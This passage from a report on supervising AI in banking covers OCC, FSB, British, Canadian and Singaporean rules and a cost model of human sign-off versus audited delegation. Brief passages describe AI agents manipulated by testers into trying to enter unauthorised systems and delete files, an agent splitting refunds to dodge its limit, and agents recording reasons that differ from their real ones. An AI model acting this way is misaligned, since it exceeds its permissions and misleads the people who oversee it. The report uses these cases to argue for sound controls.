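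The most important exclusion here is generative and agentic AI, which the agencies left out as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore does not cover the invented bank's dispute system, which reads letters and courier records and writes to customers, though it would cover a simpler statistical model that estimated the chance of a valid claim. The guidance can also cover only part of a system. If an AI agent collects an applicant's documents and then runs an ordinary credit-scoring model, the guidance applies to the model but not to the agent that acts on its score.

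The agencies promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) does not list it between 24 April and 2 June, and Steptoe does not mention one in its account of the regulatory background in November. The request may have appeared elsewhere, but there is no clear sign that it has.

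### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC addressed the excluded systems on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), which announced a framework for examiners that distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. According to Steptoe, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had given state examiners its own AI framework two months earlier, so a state-chartered bank should consult that too.

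The OCC groups 16 components under six pillars and lists human oversight and cybersecurity under two pillars each. The table's middle column applies each pillar to the card disputes.

| Pillar | What an examiner might want to know about the dispute system | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which disputes may it decide? | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens to a customer if it is wrong? | Risk classification and criticality |
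| Control | What prevents a refusal it has no permission to make? | Human in and on the loop; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who watches it, and who answers for it? | Governance and accountability; human in and on the loop; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | Can the bank stop it and keep resolving disputes? | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
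| Assurance | What evidence is there that the controls still work? | Testing; documentation; suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge |

The framework's principle is that controls should increase with the consequences of failure or misuse, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April guidance would exclude a purely rule-based agent because it is not based on statistical theory. A bank that used only the April definition of a model to build its inventory could therefore miss the kind of agent the OCC warns about.

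Morrison Foerster reports that, under the framework, a bank may give people authority to approve a system at "meaningful lifecycle gates", such as launch or a material change. For individual outputs and actions, the OCC describes human-in-the-loop review as one possible control. It suggests that a bank calibrate human involvement to the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and the volume of work. High volume can favour closer oversight, because a fault will reach more customers, but it can also favour delegation, because reviewers will have less time for each file.

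The OCC also suggests that a bank define a system's purpose in terms that someone can test, and separate what the system may do alone from what calls for "review, approval, abstention, or escalation". This suggestion affects delegation more than sign-off. Mayer Brown notes that activity outside the defined purpose may count as a control failure even if the result appears reasonable. Suppose the invented bank's system, with a limit of $500, correctly refuses a dispute over $620. An auditor who looked only for wrong decisions would pass the file. Under the OCC's approach the bank has a problem, because a system that exceeded its limit once may do so again when its decision is wrong. The audit therefore has to check each decision against both the mandate and the evidence.

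The OCC also recognises that an AI system can take harmful actions while running normally in technical terms. An alarm that detects only outages would not go off if the dispute system refused a thousand valid claims. National Law Review lists rate limits, restricted permissions, fallback procedures and ways to suspend an agent among the safeguards that banks should consider. According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance, since an acceptable monthly average can hide serious failures in a single afternoon.

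The OCC wrote the framework as a resource for examiners, and it does not bind banks. Steptoe reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that examiners may still refer to it when they evaluate a bank's AI under existing standards. A sensible bank will prepare for the framework's topics without treating its 16 components as new obligations.

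### When a signature lowers the tier

The OCC's illustrative method sorts uses of AI into four tiers by seven factors: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (where the system comes from). Jones Day describes Tier 1 as the most critical, where the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances, and Tier 4 as the lowest, with human control and no exposed customer or financial data.

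The examples in Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) show the difficulty with these tiers. The OCC places "real-time credit decisioning" in Tier 1 and "SI-assisted underwriting" in Tier 2. A bank's AI system that refuses loans within seconds would be in Tier 1. If the bank adds an underwriter who sees each recommendation and presses a button to confirm it, the arrangement looks like assisted underwriting, which is in Tier 2, even though the model, the data and the applicants are the same.

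The new signature changes one of the seven factors, autonomy. It may also help with reversibility, because the underwriter can correct a refusal before the applicant receives it. A wrongful refusal still matters as much to the applicant, and the model is no easier to explain.

Whether the risk has fallen depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If reviewers at the invented bank catch half of the 400 wrong decisions a month, 200 get past them. If they are rushed and catch only one in twenty, 380 get past, nearly as many as with no review. A form with a box for "human approval" would look the same in both cases.

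National Law Review reports the OCC's view that reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt an action, and that clicking a button is not necessarily meaningful oversight. Its article *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* adds that a high volume of approvals may undermine oversight. The OCC prescribes no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. An examiner who finds underwriters confirming hundreds of refusals a day can treat the system as a Tier 1 use.

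However, the examiner has to notice first. A bank that borrows the method for its own inventory will usually assign the tier itself, and the department that owns the system has an incentive to prefer the lower tier. A system placed in a lower tier may be tested less rigorously, and may skip the tests that would have shown how little the reviewers catch. A bank that openly delegates the same decision, with a low money limit and a serious audit, may be placed in Tier 1 and face more scrutiny, even though its control is stronger.

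A bank can avoid this by assigning the tier twice. It first classifies the system as though nobody reviewed its output, and that tier determines how much testing and validation the system gets. The second tier gives credit for human review only to the extent that tests have shown reviewers catching errors. If nobody has measured the catch rate, the second tier is the same as the first. The bank should repeat the classification whenever it shortens or removes a review, since Steptoe points out that a change in an agent's authority can materially alter its risk.

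### What a missing approval now costs

Federal law allows supervisors to act against a bank for an "unsafe or unsound practice" but does not define the phrase. Without taking formal enforcement action, examiners can issue a matter requiring attention, a written finding that the bank has to correct. Under the older approach, an examiner could issue one over a late validation report or a missing approval record without showing that the lapse had cost anyone money, so banks collected documents and signatures.

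The OCC and the FDIC narrowed this discretion in August 2026 with a rule on unsafe or unsound practices. Under their October 2025 proposal, such a practice would have to depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It would also need to have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if continued, to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A matter requiring attention would need a similar link to financial harm, or an actual violation of banking law. Examiners could still suggest improvements, but could not treat these suggestions as matters requiring attention.

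On those terms, a missing approval matters much less by itself. The invented bank's 400 errors a month, at $150 each, cost $60,000 a month, or $720,000 a year, which would not materially harm a bank with $30 billion in assets. If the committee had lost the minutes recording its approval of the dispute system, an examiner would find it very hard to call their absence an unsafe or unsound practice. A missing approval could still qualify if the system could do enough harm to damage the bank, such as an agent that moves money between institutions without a limit.

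The test measures harm to the bank, so it can miss harm to customers. When the system wrongly refuses to refund $180 for headphones, the customer loses the money, but the bank may be no worse off until she complains. Even thousands of such refusals might not affect the bank's finances. Consumer law has to deal with them, chiefly through Regulation Z, which requires the bank to investigate before rejecting a claim that goods never arrived.

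Supervisors are still deciding how to treat violations of that kind. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* lists revised OCC manuals on enforcement and matters requiring attention (Bulletin 2026-41) and a proposed rule on matters requiring attention for violations of law (Bulletin 2026-42). Other supervisors also have a say. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has the main authority to examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with federal consumer financial law. The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, is not a party to the August rule.

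A bank that keeps human sign-off mainly to have a name on every file therefore gets less for its money than it used to. Records that help the bank prove it conducted a reasonable investigation, or find customers it has harmed, are as valuable as before, but a signature without a record of what the reviewer read helps with neither.

### The card disputes in the tiers

The OCC's examples do not clearly place the dispute system in one tier. It writes to customers, and "agent-initiated customer communications" are in Tier 2. Under delegation it also decides whether customers get their money back, which suggests Tier 1, but published descriptions of that tier differ on how much impact is required. Jones Day says a possible impact on customers or finances is enough if the system has significant autonomy. National Law Review describes Tier 1 as covering partly or fully autonomous uses with a "high"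 impact. A dispute over $180 easily meets Jones Day's description, but it is doubtful that it meets National Law Review's.

The bank would do well to put delegated refusals in Tier 1 because of the number of disputes. A single wrongful refusal does modest harm and the bank can reverse it, but one fault could affect thousands of customers before anyone noticed. Delegated refunds could go in Tier 2, since a wrong one mostly costs the bank its own money, although it can also cost the shop money if the bank recovers the sum from it. Under sign-off, refusals resemble assisted underwriting and could move to Tier 2 once the bank has measured how often its reviewers catch errors. Tier 4 is not an option under either arrangement because the system handles customers' financial data.

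Whatever the tier, an examiner could ask how the bank controls the system. Steptoe suggests that banks be ready to show risk assessments, limits on autonomous actions, test results, procedures for escalation and overrides, and records of incidents. National Law Review advises keeping enough records to reconstruct important outputs and actions, including records of inputs, the agent's use of tools, approvals, overrides and system changes. The next table adapts these suggestions to the card disputes.

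| Subject | Evidence under sign-off | Evidence under delegation with audit |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Approval of the system; the rule on which proposals need a reviewer | Approval of the system; the mandate and the name of its owner |
| A single dispute | The proposal, what the reviewer could see, the time spent, the outcome and the reason for any override | The evidence the system used, its actions, the version, the part of the mandate that applied and the decision |
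| Whether the control works | Tests of the catch rate; training records; files per reviewer per day | Audit samples and error rates; breaches of the mandate; action on earlier findings |
| Changes | Approvals of new versions; tests of whether reviewers still notice the errors | Approvals of new versions; tests against each limit in the mandate |
| Stopping the system | The plan for a backlog or absent reviewers | The name of the person who can suspend it; the date and result of the last test |
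| An error that affected many customers | The overrides that should have revealed it; the look-back | The audit findings or alarms that revealed it; the look-back |

The look-back needs the same evidence under human sign-off and under delegation with audit. Legal 500 reports that, after an AI system goes wrong, the OCC envisages a bank identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and independently verifying that it has completed the work. If the system failed to compare addresses, the bank has to search for every refusal in which the courier's address differed from the customer's. It can do that only if it stored both addresses as data, because approval records with names and times would not identify those customers.

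A bank that is unsure how its supervisor will view a move to delegation can ask before it starts. One bank asked the OCC about its plan to automate some of its suspicious activity reports, which banks file when they suspect financial crime. The plan covered reports on structuring, the practice of splitting cash transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. The OCC offered regular discussions and timely feedback on the proposal but declined the bank's request for regulatory forbearance.

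## What financial supervisors elsewhere expect

A bank that runs its dispute system in London, Toronto or Singapore also answers to supervisors there. Supervisors in Britain, Canada and Singapore expect people to approve systems, and mostly let the firm decide which individual decisions also need a person's approval. Britain goes furthest of the three in holding a named manager personally responsible when something goes wrong.

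### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* on 15 October 2026, after a draft in June. The FSB coordinates national authorities and cannot bind a bank. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary and adaptable to each firm's size, complexity and exposure to AI. They still matter to a bank with several supervisors. The law firm Skadden expected the draft practices to influence supervisors because they brought together what the major regulators were already starting to ask for (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

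Four of the practices concern the whole firm. The board and senior managers align AI with the firm's strategy and risk appetite, and the firm assigns responsibilities, adds AI to its existing risk management, and keeps its skills and controls up to date. The other eight apply to each use of AI. The firm assesses the risk, chooses suitable technology, looks after the data, understands how the system reaches its results, tests and monitors it, arranges human oversight, protects it from cyberattack, and manages suppliers.

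Human oversight is the practice most relevant to sign-off. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the FSB ties the level of oversight to how material and risky the use is, and to how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. A firm can therefore follow the practices without having a person approve every decision.

The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offered several forms of oversight to choose from. The FSB thought a human in the loop might suit work where accuracy matters more than speed. It used "human on the loop" to cover monitoring as well as escalation, such as a chatbot alerting a person to a frustrated customer. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, it described a "human-in-command", who decides how much autonomy the system has, sets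 its guardrails and manages its overall impact. That is close to approving a mandate. The draft also listed a "kill switch" for halting or restricting a system, and ways for customers to appeal.

A firm should treat the draft's examples as illustrations. The FSB's example for a human in the loop was the approval of a health insurance claim, but the American state laws on medical necessity mainly restrict denials. An insurer that copied the example might make patients wait for a person to approve payments when no law requires it.

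### When an agent must ask for approval

CNA reports that the FSB added to its final text that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB also asked for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent should seek approval. According to InfoCom, the firm must define these conditions based on the risks of each application, so a bank cannot take a ready-made threshold from the FSB.

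The draft suggested possible triggers. A firm could prohibit some actions outright and require human approval for others, such as high-risk actions or any step outside the agent's original scope. It could require one or two people to approve financial transactions above a certain value, especially those involving customers' money. It could also deny the agent access to the payment system, so that a person has to execute each payment.

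At the invented bank, the agent might need approval to refuse a dispute over more than $500 or to close a customer's account. It might also need approval to decide a dispute about a cancelled subscription if the bank had tested it only on disputes about missing parcels. These conditions depend on the amount, the action and the subject, so the bank can enforce them without relying on the agent's confidence score, another possible trigger the draft mentioned.

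None of these triggers would have stopped the refusal of the headphones claim. It was a $180 claim for a missing parcel, and the courier's record looked complete. Triggers send people the cases that someone expected to be risky, so the bank needs an audit to find errors in the others.

The FSB also proposed triggers for moving a system from one form of oversight to another when its performance changes. For example, if the monthly audit showed the error rate rising from 2% to 4%, the bank could restore sign-off on all disputes until it found the cause. This makes delegation easier to reverse, but only if the bank still has enough reviewers. Reviewing 20,000 disputes a month would take about 19 full-time staff, each handling fifty files a day for 21 working days. A bank that delegated to save their salaries will not have them available, so it might do better to pause refusals and keep paying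 refunds.

When people approve an agent's recommendations, the draft advised firms to examine the pattern of approvals. A reviewer who never changes anything may be rubber-stamping, and one who constantly overrides the agent may have found a serious fault in it. These patterns are a useful warning, but they prove little about a particular reviewer at the dispute desk, where even someone who made no mistakes would approve 98% of the proposals.

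The FSB's draft accepted that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous, or that AI may need to do it, but insisted that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability". The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* presented the draft as a sign that human oversight was reaching its limits. It also reported that JPMorgan planned to use agents during 2026 that could run autonomously for hours, although the bank's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, thought security concerns meant longer-running agents were not ready for corporate use. Nobody can usefully approve every step of an agent that works for hours, so the bank has to choose a few points at which the agent stops and waits for approval.

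Human approval also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. DIGIT describes an FSB case study of a large life insurer, whose testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A rule requiring human approval for deletions would not help if the agent could delete files without it. The draft therefore recommended giving agents the minimum permissions their tasks require.

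Finally, the draft suggested recording an agent's reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data it used, and how it judged whether it had succeeded. An auditor of the headphones dispute might learn from such a record that the agent treated any delivery scan as success. The auditor should still compare the record with the evidence, because the reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones that produced its decision.

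### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

In its June draft, the FSB advised firms to adapt their human resources controls to AI agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". In the final version, it replaced this with advice to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

CNA reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, growing interest from firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The FSB gave no separate reason for dropping the comparison with employees, but the replacement wording suggests a concern that managers who think of an agent as a new colleague may expect it to understand the purpose of an instruction, as a person usually would.

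Banks already have rules for delegating to staff, which invite comparison with delegating to an automated agent. A new claims handler might settle disputes of up to $100, and after a year of good work her manager might raise the limit to $500. The bank also expects her to know that she shouldn't split a $900 refund into two payments to stay under her limit, and to ask someone when a file looks strange. It can discipline her if she ignores the rules. But an agent told to close disputes quickly might split the refund because nothing in its instructions forbids it, and the bank can't deter it with the threat of dismissal.

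The handler's good record is also better evidence of her future work than an agent's record is of its own, because she will probably be much the same employee next month. The FSB warns, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A year of accurate refusals by one version is weak evidence about a version that can also search the customer's account history. The bank should test the new version before letting it keep the old limit.

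An automated system can also repeat one mistake across far more cases than a single employee handles. Suppose 1% of disputes involve a parcel delivered to the wrong address. A handler who overlooks addresses and decides 400 disputes a month gets four wrong, and her colleagues probably overlook different things. A system with the same weakness that decides 20,000 disputes gets 200 wrong. A limit on each refund works well enough for staff but does little to contain the system's errors, so the bank also needs a limit on total refunds.

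Layered sign-off also works poorly when the checkers are AI agents. Two clerks who check the same payment bring different experience to it, but two agents running the same model with similar instructions may both miss the same error. A bank that counts the second agent as an independent checker is probably getting much less protection than it thinks.

Some staff controls still work well for software. As the draft recommended, a bank can give each agent its own identity, restrict its access, and record who is responsible for it. The draft also suggested that people who did not design or build a system should monitor it after launch, for the same reason that banks don't let employees check their own work. The bank can start from its delegation rules, but it has to check whether each one depends on human judgment or fear of dismissal, and replace any part that does with a technical limit or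 a test.

### Model approval in Britain, Canada and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations on model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to British banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects such a bank to identify its models and rank them by risk, govern them, develop and use them carefully, validate them independently, and limit the damage when one performs poorly. The board approves the overall framework, and a named senior manager takes responsibility for it.

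These approvals apply to systems, and SS1/23 contains no general rule that a person must approve each output. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs or outputs, so it could well cover a system that reads letters and refuses refunds. The American guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank's dispute agent could therefore need validation under SS1/23 in London while no equivalent guidance covers the same agent in New York.

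Canada's approach is similarly broad in scope. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published a revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025 that takes effect on 1 May 2027. The revision extends the guideline to insurers, where the 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions, and expressly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model.

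Under E-23, a firm rates the risk of each model and uses the rating to decide how thoroughly to review, approve and monitor it. The firm may consider factors such as the model's level of autonomy and its effect on customers. A Canadian bank that stops having staff sign off refusals should therefore rate its dispute system again. OSFI leaves the bank to decide whether to keep the reviewers. If the bank removes them from the process, the higher rating should lead to closer monitoring.

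The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for AI risk management in November 2025. The draft covers all financial institutions and proposes a 12-month transition after the final guidelines are issued, so the final text will set firms' deadline. MAS wants the board and senior management to oversee AI risk, and expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI and assess how much each use matters. Controls throughout a system's life, including human oversight, testing and monitoring, should be proportionate to that assessment.

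MAS bases that assessment on impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance is how far the firm depends on the AI, and it can fall when a person reviews the output. This creates the same temptation as the OCC's tiers, so a bank in Singapore should also make its first assessment as if it had no reviewers.

British supervisors, too, take an interest in automated systems even when a person signs off the decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the examples cover tools that support staff decisions, as well as tools bought from a supplier or embedded in another product. The examples are illustrative, and the FCA leaves each firm to respond in proportion to the risk.

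The FCA has no separate rulebook for AI. As Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains, firms must apply existing rules, above all the Consumer Duty, which requires them to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA considers monitoring live outcomes good practice and criticises inflexible automated processes that create barriers for vulnerable customers. A British bank therefore has a further reason to run a decision audit, even if its staff sign off every refusal. It also has to give customers who cannot use the automated process another way to dispute a charge.

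Most British firms that use AI agents have so far kept people in charge of decisions. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed firms on AI and published the results on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The firms that took part may be keener on AI than the rest of the sector.

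### A named manager in Britain

Britain's Senior Managers Regime gives individual executives responsibility for defined parts of a firm. It began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so a regulator investigating the dispute system can find out which executive was in charge.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can act against the manager if the firm broke a regulatory requirement in an area she was responsible for managing and the regulator proves that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. A wrong refusal does not automatically make her liable. In a speech on 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, named personal responsibility for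 AI systems as a theme of the FCA's findings, according to Legal 500. She also warned firms against adding governance after deployment.

The FCA's conduct rules also require a manager to delegate her responsibilities only to an appropriate person and to oversee that person effectively. An agent is not a person, so she can't treat it as a deputy who has taken over part of her job. She can let it make decisions, but she or another executive must remain responsible for the mandate.

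The phrase "reasonable steps" can support delegation with audit. A manager responsible for 20,000 disputes a month cannot read them all, and no sensible regulator would expect her to. But she can show that she had the system tested, approved a limit, received regular audit results and acted on them. If the 200 wrong refusals over addresses began in January, a random audit of 500 files that month would contain five of them on average, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. A manager who received that finding in February and suspended the refusals would have good evidence that she took reasonable steps.

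Sign-off might leave her with weaker evidence. If reviewers caught half of the 200 errors, the other 100 wrong refusals would still go out each month, each with an employee's name on it. Those names would not show that she knew how often the reviewers were wrong or had given them enough time. She is responsible for making the review work, just as she would be for an audit.

A 2023 case gives this view some support. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier adequately. The supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but the PRA found that Abarca had not made sure TSB obtained enough assurance that this was true. The case concerned outsourcing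 and does not directly address automated decisions, but it suggests that managers should not expect a signed document to protect them if they haven't checked the basis for it.

The same regime can also push a manager towards sign-off. A regulator usually examines her decisions after customers have lost money, when the missing control looks obvious. Under delegation, the file contains a mandate showing that she knew the system would get about 400 disputes wrong each month and let it run. That may have been reasonable, but it will look bad in press coverage. Under sign-off, she can point to a reviewer for every refusal and argue that she took more care than most banks would.

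Her incentives also differ from the bank's. The bank pays $120,000 a month to review every dispute, at $6 each, and customers wait longer. A finding against her could lead to a fine and end her career. She might rationally choose sign-off to protect herself, even when an audit would find more faults for less money.

The survey can't show how often firms keep people in charge of agents' decisions because managers fear liability. Firms may simply not trust the agents yet. Delegation with evidence seems to meet the legal test better, since the regulator asks what the manager reasonably did, and a signature is very little evidence of that. But managers respond to their fears as well as to the legal test, and published examples can't guarantee that a particular audit will be enough.

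A board can reduce the pressure by approving the accepted error rate itself and recording why it preferred delegation, so the manager doesn't have to defend it as a risk she took alone. She still has to act when the audit finds something, because a report showing five wrong refusals in January, with no response by June, would be stronger evidence against her than no report at all.

### The supervisors compared

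None of the texts in the table has a general requirement that a person approve every decision. Privacy law and other laws, including the British rules on meaningful human involvement, may still require human approval.

| Supervisor | Text and status | Approval of the system | Approval of individual decisions | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Sound practices, October 2026; voluntary | Board sets direction; firm assesses each use before launch | When the firm's risk-based triggers apply | Testing and monitoring in proportion to risk |
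| Britain: PRA and FCA | SS1/23, since May 2024, for banks with approved capital models; FCA applies existing rules | Board approves the framework; independent validation | Firm decides; a named manager must take reasonable steps | Monitoring of models and customer outcomes |
| Canada: OSFI | Guideline E-23, from 1 May 2027 | Review and approval according to the model's risk rating | Firm decides | Monitoring according to the rating |
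| Singapore: MAS | Draft guidelines, November 2025; proposed transition of 12 months from final issue | Assessment by impact, complexity and reliance | Human oversight in proportion to risk | Testing and monitoring over the system's life |
| United States: OCC | April 2026 model guidance excludes generative and agentic AI; November 2026 framework for examiners is not binding on banks | At launch and after material changes | One possible control | Performance monitoring and internal audit |

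## Comparing the cost of sign-off with the cost of audit

Where the law allows either approach, a firm can compare what sign-off costs with what it saves. It should make this comparison separately for each class of decision, because a review worth paying for in a $5,000 dispute may cost more than it saves in a $20 one.

### The rule for one decision class

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and each error costs *L* on average. If nobody reviews a decision before it takes effect, the expected loss is *e* × *L*. At the invented bank, that is 2% of $150, or $3 per dispute.

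A reviewer reduces this loss but adds three costs. The review itself costs *r*. If the reviewer's catch rate is *c*, the expected loss from errors falls to e × (1 − c) × L. She will also sometimes reverse a decision that was right, which is a false override. If she does this to a share *f* of the correct decisions, and each false override costs *M*, it adds (1 − e) × f × M. Finally, the customer has to wait, at a cost of *d*. Sign-off pays when the errors it removes cost more than everything it adds:

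**e × c × L > r + (1 − e) × f × M + d**

The comparison omits the cost of the decision audit because the bank needs an audit under either arrangement, if only to find out what its reviewers miss. A bank that would audit only under delegation should add the audit's cost per decision to the left-hand side, since sign-off would save it that money.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a very similar rule for software that reads figures from documents. Review pays there only if the chance that the software misread a field exceeds the chance that the field is still wrong after review plus the review cost divided by the loss from an error. With the bank's figures, that threshold is 1% + 4%, or 5%, while the rule above gives 8%. The thresholds differ because the paper holds the error rate after review fixed, while the rule above assumes that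 reviewers catch half of the errors, so more get through when the system makes more. The second assumption seems more realistic for a dispute desk, but a bank can check by measuring how many errors its reviewers miss at different error rates.

### The card disputes under the rule

The simplest comparison sets false overrides and delay at zero, an assumption that favours sign-off. Suppose the bank audits 600 of its 20,000 monthly disputes under delegation.

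| Monthly cost | Sign-off on every dispute | Delegation with 600 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | $120,000 | $12,000 |
| Errors that remain | $30,000 | about $60,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | about $72,000 |

Sign-off halves the cost of errors but more than doubles the total cost. Each review costs $6 and prevents an average loss of $1.50. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of only $3, so the bank can't recover the cost of reviews by training its reviewers better.

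The audit would also cost more than it saves if the bank counted only the errors in the sample. At a 2% error rate, 600 files contain about 12 errors. Correcting them all saves at most $1,800, while the audit costs $12,000. To recover the other $10,200, the bank must prevent about 68 more errors a month by fixing faults that the audit reveals. That is quite possible. If 200 of the 400 monthly errors arise because the system never compares addresses, fixing that fault saves $30,000 a month, as much as all the reviewers save.

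Sign-off can still look cheap to a manager who compares it with doing the work by hand. If an employee took as long as an auditor to decide a dispute from scratch, 20,000 disputes would cost $400,000 a month, and the AI system with full sign-off cuts that to $120,000 plus the cost of running the system. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes this comparison for regulated firms and argues that a tool saves money even with full review where checking an output is much cheaper than producing it, as when software extracts fields from forms, but not where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. A bank can use this test to decide whether to use the system at all, but it still has to ask whether full sign-off is worth $120,000 a month.

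### When the answer changes

If there are no false overrides or delays, sign-off breaks even when the loss per error equals r ÷ (e × c). For the card disputes, that is $6 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5), or $600. The table shows how the break-even loss changes with the error rate and the catch rate when a review costs $6.

| System's error rate | Reviewers catch 5% of errors | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch all |
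|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $24,000 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| 2% | $6,000 | $600 | $300 |
| 8% | $1,500 | $150 | $75 |

If a new system gets 8% of disputes wrong and the bank's average loss is $150, sign-off costs about as much as it saves, so it may be reasonable in the system's first months. If the error rate later falls to 2%, the same reviews cost four times what they save. The savings depend just as much on the share of errors that reviewers catch.

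The cost of an error also varies widely between disputes, around the bank's average of $150. Suppose an error costs $1,100 on average in the largest 1,000 disputes and $100 in the other 19,000, which still gives an overall average of $150. Reviewing the large disputes costs $6,000 a month and saves $11,000 if reviewers catch ten of the 20 errors. Reviewing the small ones would cost $114,000 and save $19,000. The bank should therefore send large disputes to a person and leave small ones to the system. With the same 600 audits, its total cost falls from about $72,000 to about $67,000.

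The loss from an error can be larger or smaller than the amount in dispute. A wrong refusal can lead to a complaint that takes staff hours to resolve, while a wrong refund may cost the bank little if it can recover the money from the shop. Large disputes may also take longer to review. If a review cost $10, the break-even loss would rise to $1,000.

The bank could also apply the rule to each dispute. If reviewers catch half of all errors, reviewing a $180 dispute with a 10% chance of error saves $9 on average and is worth doing, while reviewing a $900 dispute with a 1% chance of error saves only $4.50 and isn't. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental AI, proves that a firm with a limited number of reviews should choose the cases with the largest expected savings and stop when the next review would cost more than it saves. Each extra review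 then saves no more than the one before, so the tenth reviewer a bank hires will usually add less than the first.

That proof assumes the system's estimates of its own errors are calibrated, meaning about 10% of the decisions it rates as 10% likely to be wrong are wrong. If the system wrongly put the chance of error in the headphones dispute at 1%, the expected saving from a review would be 90 cents, so nobody would review the file.

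Even a low rate of false overrides can cancel most of the benefit of sign-off. If reviewers reverse 1% of the correct decisions, they get 196 disputes a month wrong and fix 200. At $150 each, sign-off saves only 3 cents a dispute before the cost of the reviews. With a 2% error rate, there are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so if both kinds of mistake cost the same, a reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one to reduce losses. Larger disputes don't solve the problem, since a false override in a large dispute is expensive too. Under these assumptions, false overrides raise the break-even loss from $600 to $30,000.

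The cost of delay is easier to estimate. If one customer in ten calls to ask about a pending dispute, and each call costs the bank $5, waiting adds an average of 50 cents per case, not counting any hardship to the customer.

The rule also assumes that one error does not cause another. That is roughly true of card disputes, but an AI agent may use the result of one step in the next, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model in which the harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Because of this effect, reviewing only some actions can be the cheapest policy, whereas otherwise it would be cheapest to review all or none. In the book's example, an unreviewed action does harm worth a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The model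 is conceptual and isn't based on estimates from real agents, so a bank shouldn't adopt the fifth as a target. The reasoning does suggest reviewing the steps that many later steps depend on.

### Adding a second reviewer

Some banks respond to doubts about one reviewer by adding another. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one person can approve it.

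Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If two reviewers must both approve, and their mistakes are independent, 81% of good projects and 4% of bad ones get through. If either can approve, the figures are 99% and 36%. Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. Which rule is better depends on how many projects are bad and how much each kind of mistake costs.

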